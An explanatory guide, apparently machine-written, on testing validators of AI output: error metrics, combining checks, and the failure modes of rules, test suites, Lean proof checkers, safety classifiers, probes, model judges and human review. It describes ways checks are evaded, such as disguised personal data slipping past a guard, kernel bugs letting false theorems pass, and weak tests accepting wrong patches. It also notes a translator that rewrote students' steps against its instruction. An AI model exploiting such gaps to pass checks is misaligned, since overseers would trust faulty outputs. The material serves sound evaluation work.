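# How to test validators of AI model output, and when adding more of them stops helping

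## What a validator does and how its errors are counted

A validator is a check outside an AI model that accepts, rejects or scores the model's output. The generator is whatever the validator checks, either a single model or a system built from several. Some validators are a few lines of code that test whether an output has the right format. Others run a program against a suite of tests, check a mathematical proof step by step, or apply a classifier trained to recognise dangerous content. A second language model or a person can also act as a judge.

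*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers of solutions, puts this formally. The generator (a "solver" in that paper) is a function from a problem to a solution. The validator is a function that takes the problem and the solution and returns 0 or 1. A separate function records whether the solution is correct, and the validator errs when its verdict disagrees with that record. Many validators return a score instead, and someone chooses the threshold for rejection. A stricter threshold catches more bad outputs but also rejects more good ones, so an error rate for such a validator applies only at the threshold where it was measured.

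### What happens after the verdict

A validator's verdict has no effect until the surrounding system acts on it. The system can block the output, have the generator produce another, send the output to a more resource-intensive check, choose among several candidates, or train the generator on the result. The consequences of a validator's mistake depend on which action the system takes.

When the system blocks rejected outputs, a wrong acceptance lets a bad output reach the user, and a wrong rejection withholds a good one. Wrong rejections can be common on some kinds of input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its safety classifiers wrongly stopped 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. When the system regenerates rejected outputs, a wrong rejection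 only leads to one more attempt, while a wrong acceptance makes the system stop at a bad answer.

When a system escalates, the outputs its validator flags go to a more resource-intensive check, often a human reviewer, so every flag takes up reviewing time. When a system instead submits the highest-scoring of many candidates, success depends on how often the outputs at the very top of the score range are right, and the validator's average performance matters much less (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*).

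In training, the validator's verdict becomes a reward, and the generator shifts towards whatever earned it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of this practice, points out that the usual training method amplifies everything the validator accepts, including mistakes. A wrong acceptance in training can therefore alter later outputs, while in the other four uses it spoils only one.

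### Two meanings of "false positive"

A validator can accept a bad output or reject a good one, and papers use "false positive" for both errors. Gupta and Joshi, like Iyengar, treat a pass as the positive result, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the validator accepted. In work on safety filters, a flag is the positive result. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 such filters, a high false-positive rate means that a filter refuses too much safe content, and *ConceptGuard* (2025) defines the rate as the share of safe prompts that are blocked.

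A paper's field is only a rough guide to which error it calls a false positive. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that mark an AI agent's work against a checklist, but it treats "unmet" as the positive class, as work on safety filters does. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), about a model that checks economic theory, likewise calls a spurious objection a false positive. Someone who compares a 5% false-positive rate from one paper with a 5% rate from another may therefore be comparing opposite errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection", which are much harder to misread.

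From here on, a miss is a bad output that the validator accepts, and a false alarm is a good output that it rejects. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that the validator rejects, and the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. The base rate is the share of outputs that are bad before any check. The precision of a flag is the share of rejected outputs that are bad, and the accuracy after checking is the share of accepted outputs that are good. The table translates these terms.

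| Term used here | Where "positive" means a pass | Where "positive" means a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | True negative rate | True positive rate, recall, sensitivity |
| Miss rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| False-alarm rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| Precision of a flag | Negative predictive value | Precision, positive predictive value |
| Accuracy after checking | Precision, positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |

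Error rates can also mislead when the denominator is wrong or missing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) ran a model judge over 500 answers to maths problems and counted 168 wrong answers accepted and 81 right answers rejected. It reports these as 33.6% and 16.2%, which are shares of all 500 answers, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages without the denominator. The miss rate should be a share of the wrong answers only. At least 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, which makes the miss rate at least 40%.

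### A worked example

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad, and a validator has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The validator rejects 90 of the 100 bad outputs and accepts the other 10. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 good outputs, so only 90 of its 585 rejections, or 15.4%, are correct. It accepts 9,415 outputs in total, 10 of them bad, which reduces the share of bad outputs from one in 100 to roughly one in 940.

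A catch rate of 90% is compatible with a precision of 15.4% because good outputs outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so a thin slice of the good ones outweighs nearly all of the bad. With $b$ for the base rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $a$ for the false-alarm rate, the two shares are

$$\text{precision of a flag} = \frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)a}$$

$$\text{accuracy after checking} = \frac{(1-b)(1-a)}{(1-b)(1-a) + b(1-c)}$$

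Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the same pair of formulas for medical tests.

Both shares change with the base rate, even if the validator stays the same. In the example, the precision of a flag rises to 67% at a base rate of 10% and falls below 2% at 0.1%. When bad outputs are rare, the false-alarm rate limits precision. Catching every bad output would raise the example's precision only from 15.4% to 16.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 64.5%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and it applies directly to monitors of AI agents. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) assumes that 8.1% of a coding agent's runs go wrong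 and calculates a precision of 60% for a model judge (95.4% caught, 5.6% false alarms) and 8.9% for pattern-matching rules (86.1% caught, 77.8% false alarms).

Iyengar proves that if a system draws many independent attempts at a task and submits a random one of those the validator accepted, its chance of being right levels off at exactly the accuracy after checking. With the validator in the example, a generator that is right 30% of the time can reach at most 80%, however many attempts it makes.

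*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers mathematical research in which a model screens candidate proofs and experts read only those that pass. The number of candidates an expert reads for each valid one is one divided by the accuracy after checking. If one candidate in 100 is valid, a screen with the example's rates reduces that number from 100 to about 11. Because a valid proof that the screen rejects is lost, Nie and colleagues first cap the false-alarm rate, then maximize the catch rate within that limit.

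Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, does not show any of this. The validator in the example gives 9,495 correct verdicts out of 10,000, or about 95%, while one that accepts everything would score 99%. Dücker and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. In their data, 66.3% of the checklist items were met, so a verifier that always answers "met" would score 66.3% without finding a single failure. In Nie and colleagues' setting, a useless validator would score well by rejecting everything.

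A single error rate can also mislead. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked models to write checking programs for agent tasks. On one family of tasks, the programs from GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the attack cases, which are outputs built to fool a checker, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

### Combining verdicts

A system with more than one validator needs a rule for when they disagree. A strict rule blocks an output if any validator rejects it, while a lenient rule blocks it only if all of them do. With three or more validators, the majority can decide.

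These rules go by many names. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists "believe the positive" for the strict rule and "believe the negative" for the lenient one, where a positive test corresponds to a flag. Nie and colleagues call them pessimistic and optimistic voting. The labels AND and OR need the most care, because "release if A and B accept" and "block if A or B rejects" are the same rule.

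If two validators err independently and each has a 10% miss rate, the miss rates multiply under the strict rule, so both miss 1% of bad outputs and together they catch 99%. A good output must pass both validators, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. Under the lenient rule, the catch rates multiply to 81% and the false-alarm rates to 0.25%. For a majority of three equal, independent validators, each with catch rate $c$, the combined catch rate is $3c^2 - 2c^3$, or 97.2%. Replacing $c$ with the false-alarm rate $a$ gives a combined false-alarm rate of 0.725%.

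The next table shows the results of applying the rules to the 10,000 outputs. The last column gives the number of validator runs needed if the system calls each validator only when its verdict can still change the outcome.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Precision of a flag | Validator runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 15.4% | 10,000 |
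| Two, any rejection blocks | 99% | 9.75% | 1 | 965 | 9.3% | 19,415 |
| Two, both must reject | 81% | 0.25% | 19 | 25 | 76.6% | 10,585 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 0.725% | 3 | 72 | 57.5% | 20,959 |

Only majority voting improves on the single validator in both error rates, and it needs about twice as many runs. Böttcher and colleagues show that running validators one after another instead of at the same time saves money without changing the error rates.

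Deployed systems usually apply the strict rule through series gating, where an output is released only if every validator accepts it. Each added gate brings its own false alarms and can't reverse earlier ones. Five validators like the one in the example together reject 22.6% of good outputs, and ten reject 40.1%. A designer who tracks only misses won't see this problem, because misses fall as gates are added.

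Escalation applies the lenient rule. A cheap validator checks every output, and a more expensive one rules on those it flags. In the example, the expensive validator checks 585 outputs instead of 10,000. The weakness, as Fanshawe and colleagues note for medical tests, is that the better test never runs on a case the first one misses. In the example, the catch rate would stay at 90% even if the second check were a flawless human reviewer. Adding stages can lower it further. Five stages in a row, each catching 90% and each required to confirm the flag, catch 59% together. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives the same calculation for a ten-stage cascade, which catches about 60% when every stage catches 95%.

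The two designs are easy to confuse. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes "confirmation", which sends what the first validator flags to a second and blocks only if both flag it, from "screening", which sends what the first validator passes to the second and blocks if either flags it. The paper reports that a prior implementation had combined the running cost of confirmation with the detections of screening, which no single system delivers together. With the rates used here, confirmation calls the more expensive second validator 585 times and screening calls it 9,415 times.

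These trade-offs reliably run in the same direction. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings. The classifiers were hardly independent, since all were built on one underlying model, but requiring two flags still gave the best precision (0.930), accepting either flag gave the best recall (0.854), and a majority vote gave the best balance.

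The size of the gain is less certain, because the 99%, 81% and 97.2% figures all come from multiplying one validator's rates by another's. This is valid only if one validator missing an output doesn't change the probability that the other misses it too. Böttcher and colleagues also make this assumption, and explain that it is common in the medical literature because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how their tests depend on each other.

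Without independence, the individual error rates only put bounds on the combined rates. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* states that the strict rule's false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the individual rates, and that the lenient rule's catch rate is at least the sum of the individual catch rates minus one. For two validators like the one in the example, the strict rule may therefore catch anywhere from 90% to 100% of bad outputs and raise false alarms on 5% to 10% of good ones. In the worst case, the second validator doubles the false alarms and catches nothing new. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that highly accurate model judges made the same error together at 7.7 times the rate that independence predicts. At that ratio, nearly 8 of the 100 bad outputs would get past both validators, compared with 1 in the table. How much a second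 validator helps therefore depends on whether real validators err independently, which can't be determined from their individual error rates.

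## The main designs of validator and how each one fails

Two validators are more likely to make the same mistakes if they read the same material and reach their verdicts in similar ways. Two language models judging an essay can both misread the same sentence. A test suite can't make that mistake because it runs code and ignores the prose around it, but it can miss errors that its tests don't cover.

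Every design of validator can fail when its specification doesn't match its intent. The specification is what the validator checks, such as a pattern, a set of tests or a list of criteria, and the intent is what the people who set it up wanted from the output. A validator can apply its specification correctly and still accept bad outputs, because the specification omits or misstates a requirement.

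### Rules and schemas

A rule compares the text of an output with a fixed pattern. A schema is a rule for structured data that lists the fields an output must contain and the type and permitted range of each. Both run in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, always give the same verdict on the same output, and can show exactly where an output broke the rule.

Schema validators check the form of an output exactly, but they don't check its meaning. Suppose a system extracts data from invoices, and its schema requires a date, a currency and a positive total. The schema rejects every output without a total, but it accepts any positive number as the total, including one that the generator copied from the wrong line.

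Rules work poorly when the task requires judging meaning. For instance, the pattern-matching rules that Felicia and colleagues tried on coding agents flagged most of the good runs along with the bad ones.

A rule can check more when the output contains something a program can calculate. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) checks a language model's algebra while the model is still writing. Text-search patterns pick out each equation as the model completes it, and a computer algebra system substitutes sample numbers into both sides and compares the results. If they differ, the validator interrupts the model, deletes everything after the faulty equation and adds a note with the two mismatched values. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time and needs no call to a model. On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, three open-weight models gained 1.4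 to 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the gain came from the answers in which a check had failed.

The checker tests each equation separately, without considering the problem, so a model that misreads the question but calculates correctly passes every check. The checker also misses mistakes in prose. When it can't evaluate an equation or runs out of time, it lets the model continue, so a derivation with no flagged errors may contain equations it never checked.

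Custom checking programs have subtler versions of these problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes two collections of unsolved maths problems with answers that a program can check, such as a graph or a formula with certain properties. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches a reference value to high precision, which is evidence that the formula is correct but not proof. It also needs a model judge to reject formulas that merely contain the value. FrontierMath: Open Problems dropped two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

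### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares what happens with what should happen. It needs a working copy of the software and some computing time, but writing good tests takes most of the effort.

The benchmark SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks for a patch, a code change that fixes the bug. The tests come from the fix that the project's developers made. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, which checks whether the patch broke anything else. The benchmark accepts a patch only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened for problems.

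The developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, and the tests are much weaker at distinguishing right fixes from wrong ones in general. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) adds that the benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed along with their fix. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks behaviour that other files test.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The patch has to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses a password that is already text, so 25 patches passed even though they don't convert the password to text and fail when it is a number.

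To find more such cases, Yu and colleagues looked for lines of code that a fix affects but no test runs, and had a language model write tests for them. They also had a model write plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then added tests to reject those patches. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

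That 19.8% is a share of accepted patches, so it puts the accuracy after checking at about 80% and isn't a miss rate. It also depends on the quality of the new tests. A language model wrote them, and Yu and colleagues needed extra steps to loosen tests that rejected valid alternatives, so some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistaken, which would make the figure too high. It could also be too low if some wrong patches pass even the stronger tests.

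These tests can't measure some of what people want from code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half, after an adjustment for inconsistency among the maintainers. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the fault or broke other code, which better tests might catch. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which a test of behaviour doesn't measure.

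Tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

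One task asks for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the developers happened to create for their own fix. A working solution without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another task, the tests cover three faults that the developers had fixed together, but the description covers only one of them.

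These percentages count tasks, so they aren't false-alarm rates. They also come from tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are probably overrepresented. If the other 362 tasks were faultless, the 82 flawed ones would be 16.4% of the benchmark. METR examined 31 rejected patches covering 27 tasks and found valid patches for only one task. The two results are compatible because a flawed test does harm only when someone submits a correct solution that it can't accept. This happens more as models improve and stop failing the easy tasks.

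In that audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it has since withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected them and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

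The broken tasks had four main kinds of fault. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions can cause correct work to fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in only 4.1%. Careful preparation doesn't rule these faults out. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks for these problems.

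### Proof checkers

A proof checker covers every case, not just the inputs someone chose for a test suite. Lean, the proof assistant used in most of the work described here, is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to verify each step.

Adamczewski and Bloom use Lean to grade AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system must prove a conjecture or its negation. A program called Comparator then compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. The statement and every definition it depends on must match the trusted copy exactly. Comparator permits no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and it rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which Comparator runs.

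That trust is well founded but not absolute. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel faults within a week, each of which let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. Ramana Kumar found the other, which could be exploited even with Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. Kumar had used it in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, according to the developers' account excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this fault but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

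A much more common failure is a correct proof of the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The faithful version assumes that the set $K$ isn't empty and states that some point $x$ in $K$ satisfies $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$.

Another version omits the assumption that $K$ isn't empty. This makes the statement false, because an empty set has no point where $f$ could attain a maximum, so a mathematician with a sound argument could never get it accepted. The last version swaps the order of "some" and "every", so that each $y$ has its own $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$. Choosing $x = y$ proves this, and the kernel would rightly accept the proof, but it establishes nothing about maxima. According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current systems that translate mathematics into Lean accept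 all three versions.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found similar errors in a standard benchmark. Some formal problems leave out part of the original question, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. A model that proves the easier version still gets full credit.

The translation can also hide the mistakes someone wants to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that the system handled 2% of correct steps unfaithfully (18 of 1,038), but 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the step didn't compile in Lean as written. The translator kept revising the step until it compiled, which corrected the student's error despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

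Translation can be partly checked. If a problem has only one answer, but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tried this on formal statements from several translation models. Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements and proofs of two answers for 5.4%, so about 12% of the statements with an accepted proof were demonstrably unfaithful. The experiment deliberately started half of the translations from a wrong answer, which may have raised the rate. However, the method can't detect unfaithful statements for which only one answer can be proved.

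A person still has to read the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their formal conjectures from a public library and generated the other 18 automatically. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, reviewed each of the 18. Reading a statement is much less work than checking a long proof, which is the main attraction of the design. The main drawback is that the generator has to write its argument in Lean and sometimes rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks. A correct argument can fail for that reason alone, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

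### Trained safety classifiers

Nobody can write a complete formal specification for a question such as whether a text helps someone build a weapon, so developers train a classifier on labelled examples, usually by adapting a small language model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India, starts from a written policy with 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. A language model generates example prompts for each subcategory, and the classifier learns to return a verdict and a category.

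A classifier trained this way can learn to react to vocabulary and ignore the user's purpose. A question about malware may come from a criminal, a journalist or a security team, so the developers paired each harmful subcategory with harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change what the user wants. The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version still averaged a 4.3% false-alarm rate and a 9.5% miss rate over seven benchmarks. These mistakes tend to cluster near the policy's boundary, so the average error rate can be low even when one group of legitimate users constantly gets refusals.

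A classifier's input matters as much as its training. *HaloGuard 1.0* reads only the prompt and runs before the generator, so the generator uses no compute on blocked requests. But it has to predict whether an answer would be bad without seeing one. It will therefore block prompts that the generator would have refused or answered safely, and it can't detect a harmful answer to an innocent question.

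A classifier that reads only the output checks what the user would receive, but it lacks the context. For example, "Yes, you can take both together" may be harmless if the user asked about two vitamins, but it is dangerous if they asked about two medicines that interact.

An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up to its paper on safety classifiers, the exchange classifier assesses the prompt first, then rereads the conversation at intervals as the generator writes, so it can stop a response partway. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of separate classifiers for prompts and outputs, and hired attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. The added context may not account for all of that improvement, because the exchange classifier was also larger than the output classifier it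 replaced.

### Probes

A probe reuses calculations that the generator has already made, which takes less computation than running a second language model. At each of its layers, the generator computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe takes each token's activations from one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over all tokens to get one number for the whole text.

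Let $x_j$ be the list of activations for token $j$, $n$ the number of tokens, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. The score is

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the system flags the text if $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Developers run labelled texts through the generator, record the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. This works to the extent that harmful and harmless texts differ along a consistent direction in the activations.

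The probe adds one multiplication per activation for each token. For a generator with 50 billion parameters and 5,000 activations in the chosen layer, this adds 5,000 multiplications to roughly 50 billion. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were somewhat more elaborate than the linear version and had error rates comparable to those of Google's Gemini models used as classifiers, with less than one ten-thousandth of the computation.

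Probes fail when inputs differ from the texts they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average score of a long document. Using the highest token score instead avoids this, but then a single stray score can cause a harmless text to be flagged. A compromise is to average the scores over each short window of neighbouring tokens and use the highest average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise smooths its probe's scores over consecutive tokens to prevent such false positives.

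Training on long documents would fix this directly, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that it would raise the cost of training more than tenfold. Their improvements also did little against attackers who adapt to the probe. A company that uses the generator only through another company's service usually can't obtain the activations, so it can't use a probe.

A probe takes very little compute and gives a graded score, so it suits a cascade with two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues accept prompts with low scores, flag those with high scores and send only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Plain escalation would also send the high-scoring prompts to the language model.

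### Model judges

A model judge is a general language model instructed to evaluate an output. The instructions usually include a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "cites the correct statute" or "states the dose in milligrams". The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, or gives an overall grade, and the system converts the result into a score and compares it with a threshold. Some judges return only a verdict, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Others choose the better of two outputs.

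The rule for converting the judge's marks into a score is also a specification, and it can be wrong even if the judge marks every item correctly. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and a pass threshold of 0.7, an output that meets four of them scores 0.8 and passes, even if the criterion it fails is the dose. Making that criterion mandatory would solve the problem, but someone has to think of doing so in advance.

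Judges are flexible because changing the rubric changes the check without any training, but they cost more than a probe or a small classifier. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges priced from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens in April 2026. At those prices, checking 10,000 outputs costs between $4.50 and $150 if each output and its rubric total 3,000 tokens, not counting the text the judge writes.

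A judge's verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality. Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever output comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins departed from one half. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the bias but doubles the number of judgments. Repeated runs alone don't reveal it, because a judge can be consistently biased. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a departure of 0.125, gave nearly the same verdicts each time. Position bias between outputs doesn't affect a judge that accepts or rejects one output at a time.

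Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of content. Norman and colleagues found almost none of it, despite the bad reputation it gained from work in 2023. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge. They used a single rubric for comparing pairs, so a judge that marks individual outputs against other criteria would need its own test.

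Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour text from itself or a closely related model. The bias audit by Norman and colleagues covers only position and length, so a good result there is no evidence about self-preference. Self-preference matters most when one model both generates and judges, because the model may approve its own characteristic errors. Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but the two models may still err on the same outputs.

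### Human review

People can notice faults that no one thought to put in a specification, which is why the audits of SWE-bench relied on them. But human review takes a lot of work. Reviewing 138 tasks six times each took at least 828 expert reviews, for a benchmark of 500 tasks. In First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty expert referees graded 39 mathematical proofs by AI systems, with two or three referees for each proof. Grading each new system takes the same effort again.

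Reviewers also disagree. METR mixed the AI-written patches with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. Rejecting the other 32% would be a terrible false-alarm rate for any validator, but the maintainers worked without their usual automated tests and looked at old code. On average they rated the human-written patches about 90% of the way to acceptance, so much of the disagreement seems to be about final details of style and completeness. A single reviewer's verdict is still a noisy measure of whether a patch is acceptable, and METR had to divide its other results by 68% to allow for that.

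More reviewers and an agreed list of faults reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers and the AI agents chose overlapping categories of fault in 74% of cases, and OpenAI sent disagreements among the engineers for further review.

Fatigue is harder to measure. It is most likely to matter where flags have low precision, because reviewers tend to skim when they face a long queue of false alarms. A short, well-paid study may therefore underestimate the error rate of someone who works through such a queue every day.

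The table compares the designs.

| Design | Evidence used | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and schemas | The output's text or structure, sometimes with a calculation | Milliseconds of processor time | Accepts well-formed outputs with the wrong content |
| Test suites | The behaviour of code on chosen inputs | Modest to run, expensive to write well | Accepts faults that no test exercises and rejects valid solutions the tests did not anticipate |
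| Proof checkers | A formal statement and its proof | Little human checking, but heavy work to write the proof formally | Accepts a correct proof of a statement that differs from the intended one |
| Trained safety classifiers | The prompt, the output or the whole exchange | One run of a small model, plus training data | Errs near the policy's boundary and on text whose meaning depends on context it lacks |
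| Probes | The generator's internal activations | Almost nothing per output, but needs access to the generator | Loses accuracy on inputs unlike its training data, such as long documents |
| Model judges | The output and a rubric, sometimes with a second output for comparison | One or more calls to a language model | Favours a position, a length or its own kind of text, and applies a faulty rubric faithfully |
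| Human review | Whatever the reviewer can read or run | Minutes to hours of skilled work per output | Handles few outputs, with disagreement between reviewers and probably more errors as they tire |

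## Measuring a validator's accuracy

Even if we know how a validator's design tends to fail, we still have to measure how often it fails on a particular generator's outputs. This requires defining what counts as bad, sampling outputs, labeling them, and comparing the labels with the validator's verdicts. If the validator returns a score, it also requires choosing a threshold. A mistake at any step can make a poor validator look accurate.

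### Defining a bad output

The definition of a bad output should be written down before anyone labels outputs, because borderline cases can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models comment on 366 faulty Python programs by students, and human experts judged the comments from six of the models. The experts called a comment bad if it was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program, and 7.6% of the comments met that definition. They accepted redundant comments, such as explanations of what the code does, but counting those as bad would have raised the base rate to 10.0%.

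For an AI agent that works in many steps, the tester also has to define when a flag counts as a catch. Felicia and colleagues tested pattern-matching rules that flagged 86.1% of the runs in which a coding agent went wrong. But only 23% of those flags came within the three steps after the agent's first wrong action, about what random timing would give. Most of the others came earlier, while the agent was still doing legitimate work. If only flags inside that window count, the rules' catch rate falls from 86.1% to about 20%, while the catch rate of the model judge in the same test falls from 95.4% to about 85%.

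Validators sometimes return nothing usable, and the tester needs a rule for scoring these cases too. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the validators' outputs had missing or mismatched fields. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which tests models that screen an agent's actions, counts a failed call on a hazardous action as a miss. This is correct if the system lets the action proceed when the call fails. If the system blocks the action instead, a failed call on a harmless action is a false alarm.

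A validator test should measure the verdict that determines what happens to the output. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for the customers of their company, Lumivate. In 100 test conversations, the release gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the system's model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge, so a test of the judge's notes would have measured a component that had no effect on release.

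### Sampling and labelling

The sample used to test a validator should come from the generator in use, on the inputs it receives. Public benchmark results are a poor substitute, because a judge's rank can differ widely between benchmarks. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where judges pick which of two chat answers people prefer, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they pick which of two answers is correct.

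Test sets written to defeat a validator are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't estimate everyday error rates. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that searches drafted emails for personal data and forbidden promises. On 29 drafts, the guard caught 11 of 16 violations (68.8%) and blocked 4 of 13 acceptable drafts (30.8%).

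The set contained ten clear violations, eight clean drafts, and 11 cases that Grynets and colleagues designed to get around the guard's list of patterns. Every miss was a disguised violation, such as a card number with separators between the digits or a promise in unusual words. Every false alarm was a harmless number in a suspicious format, such as a 16-digit order reference. The totals imply that the 11 designed cases were six disguised violations and five difficult but acceptable drafts. The guard therefore seems to have judged all 18 clear cases correctly but only two of the 11 difficult ones.

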